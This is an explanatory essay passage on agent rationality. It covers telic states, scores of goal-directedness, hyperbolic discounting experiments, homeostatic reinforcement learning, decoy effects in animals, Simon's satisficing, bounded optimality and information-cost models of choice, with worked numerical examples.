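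Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that the goal determines the states. They take the idea from the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we class different objects together as cups because they all serve the purpose of drinking. They define an experience as a sequence of actions and observations. A goal ranks probability distributions over experiences, and all the distributions it ranks equally form one "telic state". If six routes lead from your home to the park and you only want to get there, all six belong to the same telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café belong to one state and the rest to another.

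This explains how an agent can ignore most of what happens to it. But the permutation argument needs a common list of states among which to shuffle the rewards, and there is none if every goal comes with its own states. We could shuffle values among the underlying experiences instead, but those are histories, and the result would again depend on how we count them. The proposal also doesn't exclude Shah's robot, which can have one telic state for its actual twitches and another for everything else. Amir and colleagues predict that agents using telic states would learn some tasks faster, such as visiting several places in the right order and within certain times to earn a single reward at the end. A successful test would be evidence about how agents represent their goals, but not about which goals they have.

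### Scoring a goal by its predictions

We can also ask how useful a proposed goal is for predicting behaviour, as *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* does for Shah's robot. The comment concedes that a system can maximise some utility function without being goal-directed, but argues that if modelling the system as a maximiser is a good idea, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever is modelling it. Modelling the twitching robot this way is not a good idea, because we have to know all its twitches before we can write down the utility function.

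MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. They start with a decision and a utility function that the decision might serve. For every level of expected utility that the agent could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a family of predictions for agents of every degree of competence, with no assumptions beyond the goal. They then take whichever member of the family best predicts the actual behaviour and compare it with pure guessing. For a single decision with n options, the score is

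score = E[ log(predicted probability of the option chosen) ] − log(1/n)

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to the mouse moving towards the cheese, and the average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Scores add up over several decisions, so a longer task can provide more evidence of a goal.

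The score doesn't change if we double all the utilities or add a constant to them. It is always 0 for a goal that the agent's decisions can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

The score alone doesn't solve the problem of the twitching robot. If the robot always makes the same movement after the same history, a function that rewards exactly those movements predicts them perfectly and gets the highest possible score. Suppose we watch a mouse 20 times and it goes to the cheese 16 times. A function written afterwards to reward the 20 moves it made will score 0.69 per move on those trials, against 0.19 for the goal of reaching the cheese. But we can't use that function to predict the twenty-first trial,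 while the cheese goal lets us predict that the mouse will go to the cheese with 80 per cent probability. So we have to limit the utility functions we consider, or test them on behaviour that we didn't use to choose them. When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search within a class of utility functions that the investigator specifies.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such scores measure how well a formal model fits a system rather than an objective property of the system. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for cheese may be indistinguishable from one wandering about. If the cheese is a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every policy is equally good. The measure gives 0 when the mouse can't affect the outcome, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that whether it can depends on how we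 set up the model. These cases are weaker objections if we read the score as the amount of evidence for a goal, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest, because a mouse in an empty maze may want cheese without its movements showing it.

It is harder to say which goal a high score supports. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. If these always occur together, all four goals predict its behaviour equally well. We can separate some of them by experiment, for example by putting a yellow sponge in the maze, but there will always be finer distinctions that we haven't tested. If we add a second mouse, and each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

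Looking inside the system may not settle the matter. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many different ways for a classifier to recognise it, though they say the limitations of their classifiers may explain the result. The experiment is weak evidence about larger systems, where researchers usually examine a network's activity as well as its weights.

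Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools as long as investigators state their assumptions. On the as-if reading, the discounted-sum model only has to fit the behaviour well. Two investigators who choose different variables can give the same mouse different scores without either being wrong. If the goals they attribute to the mouse lead to different predictions about a new maze, they can test those predictions by putting the mouse in it.

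## Do people and animals pursue goals in this way?

Experiments on people and animals mainly test two of the model's six assumptions. The first is that each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same fraction. The second is that the same reward function applies whatever the agent's situation and options. Economists have tested the first mostly by offering people money at different dates. Biologists have tested the second by studying how an animal's choices change with its bodily needs and the number of options it has.

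### Impatience that fades with distance

If γ is constant, a reward of size A after a delay of D days is worth A × γᴰ. This is exponential discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, the value falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. A common formula is

V = A/(1 + kD)

where k measures how steep the fall is. At k = 0.25 per day, the formula gives these values:

| Choice | Value of the 100 | Value of the 110 |
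|---|---|---|
| 100 now or 110 tomorrow | 100 | 88 |
| 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31 days | 11.8 | 12.6 |

This person takes the 100 if it is available today, but would rather wait for the 110 if both rewards are a month away. The preference switches when the 100 is six days away, when both rewards are worth 40. A day's delay reduces the value of a reward that is available now by 20 per cent, but reduces the value of one that is a month away by less than 3 per cent.

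With a constant γ, the 110 is worth 1.1 × γ times as much as the 100, however far away the two rewards are. Someone with γ = 0.95 therefore waits in both cases, and someone with γ = 0.8 waits in neither.

### A plan that the planner won't follow

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that someone who makes the best possible plan for using up a fixed stock of goods will generally not keep to it later, even if nothing unexpected happens. If the weight the person gives a future date depends on how far away it is, only a constant discount rate guarantees that they will still agree with the plan when the time comes.

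Weights that depend on the calendar date don't cause preference reversals. Strotz gives the example of drinking champagne next 26 September. If he gives that day extra weight because it is his birthday, the weight stays the same as the day approaches, whereas a weight that depends on how far away the day is will change, and his plans may change with it. For the same reason, a discount that varies with the state, as in Pitis's model, need not lead to reversals.

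Suppose the person with k = 0.25 can collect either 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31. Today they plan to wait for the 110, but after day 24 they will prefer the 100. If they don't foresee this, they will take the 100 on day 30. Someone could exploit them by charging 0.50 today to swap a right to the 100 for a right to the 110, then 5 on day 30 to swap back.

Strotz says a person who foresees the change has two strategies. The first is to bind themselves in advance. In the example, waiting is worth 0.8 more than not waiting by today's values, so the person should accept a loss of up to 0.8 today to make the choice irrevocable. His examples are savings clubs with poor returns and his own decision to have his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thinks people don't bind themselves more often because they are unsure of their future tastes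 and opportunities and want to keep their options open.

The second strategy is to choose the best plan among those they will follow. Someone who does this would pay nothing today to have the later payment raised from 110 to 120, because on day 30 the 120 will be worth only 96 to them and they will still take the 100. They might pay to have it raised to 130, which will then be worth 104 to them.

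Strotz saw nothing irrational in such preferences, as long as the person takes the coming change of mind into account. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers who manage an estate one after another, each with his own favourites. This resembles the committee in Wentworth's argument, except that the members take turns instead of voting. Strotz also supposed, without measurements to support it, that most people are born with a discount that overweights the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to act as if it were constant.

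### Offers of money

Frederick and colleagues describe a 1981 study in which Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need to receive later to be indifferent between that and $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. Hyperbolic curves fit such data better than exponential ones, and experimenters have observed preference reversals in both pigeons and people.

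However, the reversal studies that Frederick and colleagues cite compare choices made at the same time. They don't show that someone who now prefers $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30 will take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

The difference matters because someone who doesn't discount can give the same answers. Suppose a person thinks there is an even chance that the payer is unreliable, and that an unreliable payer has a 50 per cent chance of disappearing each day. The $110 tomorrow is then worth 0.75 × $110 = $82.50, so the person takes the $100 now. By day 30 an unreliable payer will almost certainly have disappeared, so the later payments are worth about $50 and $55, and the person prefers the $110. If the payer is still there on day 30, the person will conclude the payer is reliable and wait another day as planned. The discounted-sum model can represent this person with γ = 1 if the state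 includes whether the payer is reliable.

Other findings cast doubt on the hyperbolic curve. Frederick and colleagues compared estimates from many studies and found that discount rates fell as delays grew longer, but the trend disappeared when they left out studies with an average delay of a year or less. In a 2001 study, Daniel Read asked people about a 24-month period and about the three eight-month periods that make it up. The discount rates for the three shorter periods were about equal, so people were no less impatient over the later ones. But they discounted more over the three periods combined than over the 24 months as a single period. No discount function allows this, because the discount factor for the whole period has to be the product of the factors for its parts.

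The rate also depends on the amount. Thaler's respondents were on average indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, and between $3,000 now and $4,000 in a year, which imply annual rates of 139 and 29 per cent. A single discount rate can fit both answers if value isn't proportional to money, and $60 is better than $15 by the same factor as $4,000 is better than $3,000. But this requires people to value each payment by itself. In the standard economic model, they should add it to everything they will spend in their lives. The value of small sums would then be nearly proportional to their amount, so $60 would be worth about four times as much as $15.

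The way a choice is presented can also affect how people value a delay. In a study by George Loewenstein, people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay an average of $54 to get it immediately. People who expected it immediately wanted $126 to wait a year. Both groups were pricing the same one-year delay, so a single function could fit both prices only if the state included what the person expected.

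Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, looked for five such anomalies among 13,629 people in 61 countries. They asked participants to choose between payments, with the amounts adjusted to local incomes. In the United States, the first choice was between $500 now and $550 in a year. Those who chose the $500 were then offered $600 in a year and, if they still refused, $750. Later questions moved both payments into the future, changed gains into losses or described the delay differently.

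All five anomalies appeared in every country, and 54 per cent of participants showed at least one. The most common was discounting gains more than losses, which 40 per cent of participants did. A person's income relative to others in the same country hardly predicted the anomalies and did not predict the overall level of discounting, although Strotz had expected imprudent planning to be most common among people with low incomes. People discounted more in countries with greater inequality and in countries with very high inflation.

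The other 46 per cent did not necessarily discount at a constant rate. Someone who always takes the money now can answer these questions consistently, and most of the anomalies were less common where inflation was high. The choices were also hypothetical, though Ruggeri and colleagues cite evidence that hypothetical choices resemble real ones. People who can save or borrow also don't have to spend a payment on the day they get it, so their choices between payments may reflect interest rates or a shortage of cash more than how they value future experiences.

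Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, question whether the hyperbolic pattern reflects preferences at all, because they found almost the same pattern in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay. So although the evidence against a single constant discount rate for money is strong, it doesn't establish that people have a stable hyperbolic discount function instead.

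### Thirst as part of the state

A thirsty animal will work for water, but one that has just drunk usually will not. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, explain this by defining reward as the reduction of a bodily deficit. Each regulated quantity, such as temperature or blood sugar, has an ideal level called its set point. The animal's drive measures how far its body is from these set points, and the reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

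Take a single need, water, with a set point of 100, and let the drive be the square of the distance from the set point. Then 20 units of water have these rewards:

| Level before drinking | Level after | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 40² − 20² = 1,200 |
| 90 | 110 | 10² − 10² = 0 |
| 95 | 115 | 5² − 15² = −200 |

The same formula makes the animal averse to risk. At level 60, a guaranteed 20 units gives a reward of 1,200, while an even chance of 40 units or nothing gives an expected reward of only 800. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, a strong need can also lower the reward for satisfying other needs, depending on how the needs are combined. This fits experiments in which hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

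If the state describes only the animal's surroundings, the discounted-sum model fails here, because no single number can be the reward for drinking 20 units of water. If the state also includes the body's water level, one fixed function gives all three rewards. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learn over states that combine their surroundings with their internal condition, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* also treats processes inside the body as part of the environment.

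Unlike adding the whole history to the state, adding the body doesn't make the model fit every possible behaviour. Experimenters can measure or control an animal's needs and then predict what it will choose. For example, Keramati and Gutkin predict that a large portion can be punishing if it takes the animal too far past the set point. They also predict that if one outcome brings the animal closer to the set point and another takes it further away, the animal will take the helpful one first.

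### Why discount at all?

Keramati and Gutkin also offer a reason for animals to discount. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. If the animal ends up at the set point, the sum of its discounted rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so if γ is below 1, the policy that maximises discounted reward also minimises the discounted sum of drives. Seeking reward is then equivalent to keeping the body stable.

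If γ = 1, the last term vanishes and the total is D₀ whatever happens along the way. For an animal that starts at level 60 and ends at 100, the totals are:

| Route | Total at γ = 0.9 | Total at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drink 40 units at once | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Wait a step, then drink 40 units | 1,440 | 1,600 |
| Let the level fall to 20, then drink 80 units | 960 | 1,600 |

Without discounting, the animal would have no reason to avoid severe thirst as long as it recovered in the end. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that stability requires some form of discounting, which could also be hyperbolic. But hyperbolic discounting would give later deficits different relative weights in the two sums, so the exact equivalence holds only for a constant γ.

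The argument also depends on defining reward as an improvement. Suppose the animal instead receives a reward at each step equal to minus its present drive. Waiting a step before drinking then lowers its total reward by 1,600 even at γ = 1, so it has a reason to drink at once without discounting. The result therefore doesn't show that an animal has to discount to stay healthy. When γ is below 1, the two definitions of reward lead to the same choices, so we couldn't tell from behaviour alone which one an animal uses. The second definition attaches reward directly to states of the body, as the discounted-sum model does.

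Much of the evidence for the theory comes from simulations that reproduce earlier experiments. In one, rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. A mechanism that only corrects existing deficits can't explain this, because the rats reacted before there was anything to correct. An agent that has learned what follows the cue and acts to minimise future deviations would react in advance.

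In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. This suggests that the reward isn't the actual reduction of the deficit. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that animals estimate the benefit of food and water from taste and smell, which would also explain why animals seek saccharin, which has no calories. To account for overeating, they add a bonus for very tasty food, and their simulated animals then settle above the set point. The bonus fits the behaviour, but the theory explains less if we can add one for any food that animals overeat.

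They also acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover rewards such as company or novelty, which don't correspond to a bodily need, and that parents sometimes sacrifice their own survival for their young.

### An inferior third option

If a maximiser with fixed values prefers one option to another, adding a third, less attractive option won't change that preference. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under a related principle, regularity, adding an option should never make an existing one more popular.

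Suppose a bee can choose between a shallow flower with a little nectar and a deep flower with a lot. A third flower, as deep as the second but with less nectar, is worse than the second, yet its presence may lead bees to choose the second more often. This is called a decoy effect. *Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys* lists reports of such effects in honeybees, starlings, hummingbirds, dogs and slime moulds. The slime mould *Physarum* has no nervous system, but according to *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, its preference between foods can change when it has more foods to choose from. Colonies of house-hunting *Temnothorax* ants avoid this inconsistency in at least some situations.

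The effect was particularly large in an experiment with the tiny worm *C. elegans*. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes tests in which worms could move towards any of three spots. When two spots had attractive odours and the third had a neutral liquid, about twice as many worms chose the first odour as the second. When a third odour replaced the neutral liquid, about twice as many chose the second odour as the first, even though only about 10 per cent chose the third.

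Random errors or differences between worms can't easily explain this result. If each worm has its own fixed ranking of the odours, the third odour can attract worms away from the other two, but it can't make a worm that prefers the first odour to the second choose the second. The share choosing the second odour therefore can't rise, but in the experiment it did. As the study's title indicates, the cause is how odours affect each other within single sensory neurons. A defender of the model could therefore say that the worm's values stayed the same and the third odour changed how the other two smelled to it. But we would still have to know which odours were present together to predict the worm's choice.

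In experiments with repeated choices, a change in the animal's needs may explain the result. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* argues that a change of context can alter the animal's state. In the water example, an animal at level 60 prefers 20 units (worth 1,200) to 10 units (worth 700), while an animal at level 90 prefers 10 units (worth 100) to 20 units (worth 0). If the third option leaves animals less thirsty during an experiment, they can reverse their preference between the other two portions even though the function stays the same. Experimenters can check this by keeping the animals' needs equal across conditions.

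Cycles of preference seem to be less common than these context effects. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* reports that honeybees have shown them when choosing among artificial flowers that differed in height and sugar. But *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* found none when mice chose between different volumes of a reward or different probabilities of getting it. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) found that male fruit flies ranked females from different genetic lines without cycles, and that the males' choices led to more offspring. The mouse and fly results support a single scale for comparing options, at least within one kind of choice, but they don't show that the scale stays the same when a third option appears.

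### What a third option can reveal

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston argued in 2014 that natural selection can favour choices that appear irrational. According to *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, an animal in their foraging model that maximises its rate of food gain violates both transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives when an option that is available now may not be available later. The food in view can then be evidence about what the animal will find next, so an option can affect the decision even if the animal doesn't choose it.

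A simple example shows how this works. A forager can eat a small item, which gives 4 units of food in one minute, or a large item, which gives 10 units in four minutes. In a poor area it can expect to find 1 unit a minute elsewhere, and in a rich area 2.5 units. A third item gives only 2 units in one minute, so it is always worse than the small item, but it grows only in rich areas. Over four minutes, the forager's expected food is:

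| First choice | Poor area | Rich area, third item in view |
|---|---|---|
| Small item | 4 + 3 × 1 = 7 | 4 + 3 × 2.5 = 11.5 |
| Large item | 10 | 10 |
| Third item | not available | 2 + 3 × 2.5 = 9.5 |

The forager should take the large item if it sees only the first two, but the small item if it also sees the third. This is because the third item is evidence that the forager could gain more by spending the four minutes on something other than the large item.

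The same reasoning could apply to food that the animal can see but not reach, since that food might still show that the area is rich. Jarvis and colleagues (2026), in *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, report the first evidence that such food influences the choices of free-ranging animals. They themselves suggest that foraging theory should take account of mental shortcuts and their likely benefits.

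The forager in the example fits the discounted-sum model if the state includes how rich the area is and the forager treats what it sees as evidence of that richness. A unit of food is then worth the same in both areas, and only the expected future differs. The forager's choices violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives if the options are taken to be the items, but not if they are taken to be the complete futures that follow from choosing those items.

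Whether this also describes a real animal depends on what the animal does when the third item stops being informative. Suppose an experimenter puts the forager in a laboratory where it always finds 1 unit a minute elsewhere, and places the third item at random. A forager that maximises its food would learn to ignore the third item and always take the large item, but one that has inherited the rule "take the small item when the third is in view" would keep following it and get 7 units instead of 10.

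In the second case, the animal is not maximising food, even though its rule may have been the best available in its ancestors' environment. Natural selection favoured animals with the rule because they left more offspring. We could invent a reward function that makes choosing 7 units optimal, but it would not represent the goal of getting food, which the evolutionary argument started from. The evolutionary defence explains why such a rule might exist, but does not show that the animal is a maximiser. An observer who assumed that the animal wanted as much food as possible would predict its behaviour correctly in the wild but not in the laboratory.

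## What changes when the agent can compute only so much?

The forager that takes the small item whenever the third is in view follows a simple rule instead of working out the best choice. People and machines also have to use such shortcuts, because calculation takes time, memory and energy. A defender of the discounted-sum model can subtract a penalty for these from the reward. On this view, an agent that settles for less than the best option may still be maximising, because finding a better one could add more to the penalty than to the reward.

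### Taking the first good option

The economist Herbert Simon set out the best-known alternative to maximising in his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. He describes a traditional "economic man" who attaches a value to every possible outcome, ranks them all and calculates which action does best. Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or can, when a choice is at all complex. He proposed a simpler procedure, now called satisficing, in which the agent sets an aspiration level, treats every outcome as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and looks for an action that leads to a satisfactory one. In a 1953 draft, he also specified that the agent takes the first satisfactory option it examines.

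This saves a lot of work. When Simon tried a procedure of this kind on two chess positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each, although there are typically about 10²⁴ legal sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each player.

Simon's other example is a person selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. The procedure treats $16,000 and $25,000 alike, although any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. Simon replies that offers may come one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or reject each one before seeing the next. The aspiration level is then the lowest price the seller will accept, and we can ask which such price is rational.

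The mathematics of optimal search answers this question. Suppose an offer can be worth anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and waiting for each offer costs 0.02. If the seller has an offer worth v, the next one is better with probability 1 − v, and when it is better, it is better by (1 − v)/2 on average. Waiting for it is therefore worthwhile as long as (1 − v)²/2 is more than 0.02, which means as long as v is below 0.8. The table compares this acceptance level with some others:

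| Accept the first offer above | Average value accepted | Average number of offers | Average cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 3.3 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

A seller who takes the first offer above 0.8 is satisficing, but no other rule gives a higher average net value. The discounted-sum model describes this seller correctly if γ = 1, each wait has a reward of −0.02, and the final reward equals the accepted offer.

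This defence predicts that the seller will lower the acceptance level to 0.6 if the cost of waiting rises to 0.08. Doing so gives a net value of 0.6, while staying at 0.8 gives only 0.5. If two acceptable offers arrive together, a maximiser takes the higher one, while a satisficer may take whichever it looks at first. Simon notes that a chess player who has found a forced mate usually plays it without looking for another. To predict which mate the player will find, we would need to know the order in which they examine moves, which we can't infer from their goal.

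The defence also assumes that the seller knows the cost of waiting and the distribution of offers. A seller who believes that offers go up to 1, when none exceeds 0.7, will wait forever for an offer above 0.8. The seller could instead learn the distribution from the offers, but then each offer also carries information about later ones, and the best acceptance level changes whenever a new offer arrives. Working out these levels takes more computation than the original problem did, and we would have to subtract the cost of that computation too.

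An agent using Simon's procedure doesn't have to estimate the cost of further information, which Simon counts as an advantage. Instead, the agent's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A seller who adjusts this way will eventually sell even if no offer exceeds 0.7. But the acceptance level depends on the seller's past, so two people with identical houses and the same offer may make different choices.

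Satisficing also removes the need for a single scale. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness can set a minimum acceptable level for each and take the first job that meets all three. They never have to decide how much salary a better climate is worth. If one acceptable job pays more and another has better weather, they take whichever they find first.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

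The defender could reply that an adjustable aspiration level is the best rule for an agent that lacks the time or computing power to calculate a better one. To make this precise, we have to specify which rules the agent could have followed. Russell and Subramanian do this in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* by maximising over programs instead of actions.

Two standards for a good agent fail when computation is limited. The first requires only that the agent eventually find the best action. A chess program could meet this standard and still lose on time because it needs 10⁵⁰ times too long to find the best move. The second requires the agent to choose the best amount of thinking for each move, but that choice also takes computation and is often harder than choosing the move.

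In their definition, a machine M can run a certain set of programs, and V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on that machine in a set of environments E. A program is bounded-optimal if

V(l, M, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E) for every program l′ that M can run

A perfectly rational agent has the best possible rule for turning observations into actions, even if no machine could compute it in time. A personal computer, however, can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them has the highest expected score in tournament chess. Such a program doesn't have to work out that it is the best, because a designer, a learning process or natural selection could have found it. The utility function is part of the designer's problem, and the agent may or may not represent it. Russell and Subramanian define it over the whole history of states, so they don't assume a discounted sum.

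One of their examples involves an agent with three decision rules. The rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run, and their recommendations are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. A deadline will arrive at some moment in the next 10 seconds, with every moment equally likely, and the agent then acts on the best recommendation it has. Some of the programs it could run have these values:

| Program | Expected value |
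|---|---|
| 2-second rule | 0.16 |
| 7-second rule | 0.21 |
| 5-second rule | 0.25 |
| 2-second rule, then 5-second rule | 0.25 |

With the last program, the agent has a recommendation worth 0.2 if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, and one worth 0.5 if it comes later. The expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other program does better. If the agent knew the deadline was at 8 seconds, it should just run the 7-second rule, whose recommendation is worth 0.7. So an agent's behaviour can change a lot when only its time limit changes. An observer who ignored the time limit might conclude that the agent's goal had changed.

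Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that reads postcodes on letters arriving at irregular intervals. The machine could use neural networks of different speeds, and the slower ones were more accurate. At the best rate, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks performed about 7 per cent better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. The sequence also handled less regular arrivals better.

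A limit on computation can change which behaviour is best, not just cause errors. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If players with unlimited computation know how many rounds they will play, their only equilibrium is to defect in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players' memories are small enough relative to the number of rounds.

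A bounded-optimal program is the best one its machine can run, but its individual choices need not maximise anything, so Turner and colleagues' theorems don't automatically apply to it. Bounded optimality can also become trivial to satisfy, much as the discounted-sum model does when states include whole histories. If a machine can run only one program, and that program makes it twitch, then twitching is bounded-optimal for every utility function. The claim that a program is bounded-optimal is therefore testable only if we have independent evidence of which other programs the machine could have run.

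Exact bounded optimality is also hard to achieve. Russell and Subramanian proved it only for very simple agents and expect it to be difficult when there are more programs to choose from. They therefore define a weaker standard, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well as any other program on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments. For example, they construct a program that handles any distribution of deadlines as well as a program designed for that distribution, if it runs on a machine four times as fast. This standard is useful to an engineer who can buy a faster machine, but less useful for predicting how the program will behave on its current one.

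### Are people's mistakes worth correcting?

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply similar reasoning to people, in what they call resource-rational analysis. The investigator describes a problem people face, lists the mental procedures they could use and the time and effort each would take, and works out which procedure gives the best result after accounting for that time and effort. The investigator then compares the resulting predictions with what people do, and revises the assumptions about the procedures and the time and effort they take if the predictions don't match.

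One of their applications concerns anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to an initial guess. Suppose someone's first guess is 100 too low and each step of thought halves the remaining error, so that the first four steps reduce it by 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. If the person loses 1 point for each unit of error and 10 points for each step, the fourth step isn't worthwhile, and they should stop with an estimate that is still 12.5 too low. If they lose 20 points for each step, they should stop with an error of 25. If they lose 10 points for each step but 2 for each unit of error, the fourth step becomes worthwhile and the error falls to 6.25. In all three cases the estimate is still biased towards the first guess, although the person is doing as well as possible.

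In experiments published in 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors while people estimated quantities. As predicted, people moved less from the initial guess when the time penalty was higher, and more when the error penalty was higher. This was true whether they had come up with the guess themselves or the experimenters had provided it.

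People adjusted their anchoring to the circumstances, which is evidence against treating it as a fixed defect. It is weaker evidence that they found the best trade-off, because someone who simply takes more care when mistakes matter more would change in the same directions. To show that the adjustment was optimal, we would have to predict its size from a separate measure of the burden of thinking. If we infer that burden from the point at which people stop thinking, we can make almost any stopping point look optimal.

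### Paying for precision

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun developed a model that puts a price on decision-making without specifying a machine or a list of procedures. The agent starts with a default distribution p₀, which gives the probability of each action if it doesn't think at all. Thinking allows it to move to another distribution p, and the further it moves, the more it pays. The agent chooses p to maximise

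Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log[p(a)/p₀(a)]

The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from the default p₀ and is 0 when they are the same. The number β is larger when thinking takes less effort. At β = 0 the agent sticks to the default, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. The optimal p(a) is proportional to p₀(a)e^(βU(a)).

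Take two options with utilities 1 and 0 and an even default. The agent chooses the better option with probability e^β/(e^β + 1), which is 73 per cent at β = 1 and 99 per cent at β = 5. At β = 1, three possible policies compare as follows:

| Chance of choosing the better option | Expected utility | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

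The default can matter as much as the utilities. If the default gives the better option a probability of 10 per cent, the agent chooses it 23 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 94 per cent at β = 5. An agent with a strong habit and little time therefore usually follows the habit.

The penalty for an action depends on the agent's own choice probabilities, so it isn't a fixed function of the state or the step. The agent therefore doesn't maximise a sum of reward over states, although it still maximises one number, and over many steps we could discount the penalties and add them up along with the rewards. No reward for the outcomes can make the 73 per cent policy uniquely optimal, for the same reason that no Markov reward can do so for random play in rock, paper, scissors.

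Doubling all the utilities changes what the agent does here, unlike in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. With utilities of 2 and 0, the agent chooses the better option 88 per cent of the time at β = 1, exactly as an agent with utilities of 1 and 0 would at β = 2. We therefore can't tell from these choices whether an agent cares more about the outcome or finds it easier to think. The choices could also come from random errors, because an agent that always takes the option it estimates to be best will choose each option with the same frequencies if the errors in its estimates have a suitable distribution.

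The model also depends on how we count options. Suppose we add an exact copy of the worse option and the default gives each of the three options a probability of one third. At β = 1, the chance of choosing the better option then drops from 73 to 58 per cent. If the worse option and its copy instead split the original 50 per cent default probability, the chance stays at 73 per cent. The modeller therefore has to decide which differences make two options distinct, as with states in the power-seeking theorems.

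The formula already appeared in another form in MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness. When the default gives every option the same probability, the most random policy that achieves a given expected utility is the one Ortega and Braun's agent would choose at some value of β. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth 0, the mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time has β ≈ 1.4.

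### Agents described by what they can achieve

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes a limited agent by how often it fails and how complicated its goals can be, without a penalty for thinking. The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward function or a discount factor. A simple goal is to bring about one of a set of states, perhaps together with a particular action, now, at the next step or at any later time. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and an agent may also have a choice between several sequences. The goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

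In their example, a maintenance robot has to deal with a faulty machine. It can repair the machine through a series of actions, each of which has to have the right result, or it can find an engineer and raise the alarm. If the repair is difficult, the engineer is the better choice. An agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less,

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × highest possible chance of success

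If the best possible robot would succeed 80 per cent of the time, a robot with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues don't require the robot to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which they say current agents violate.

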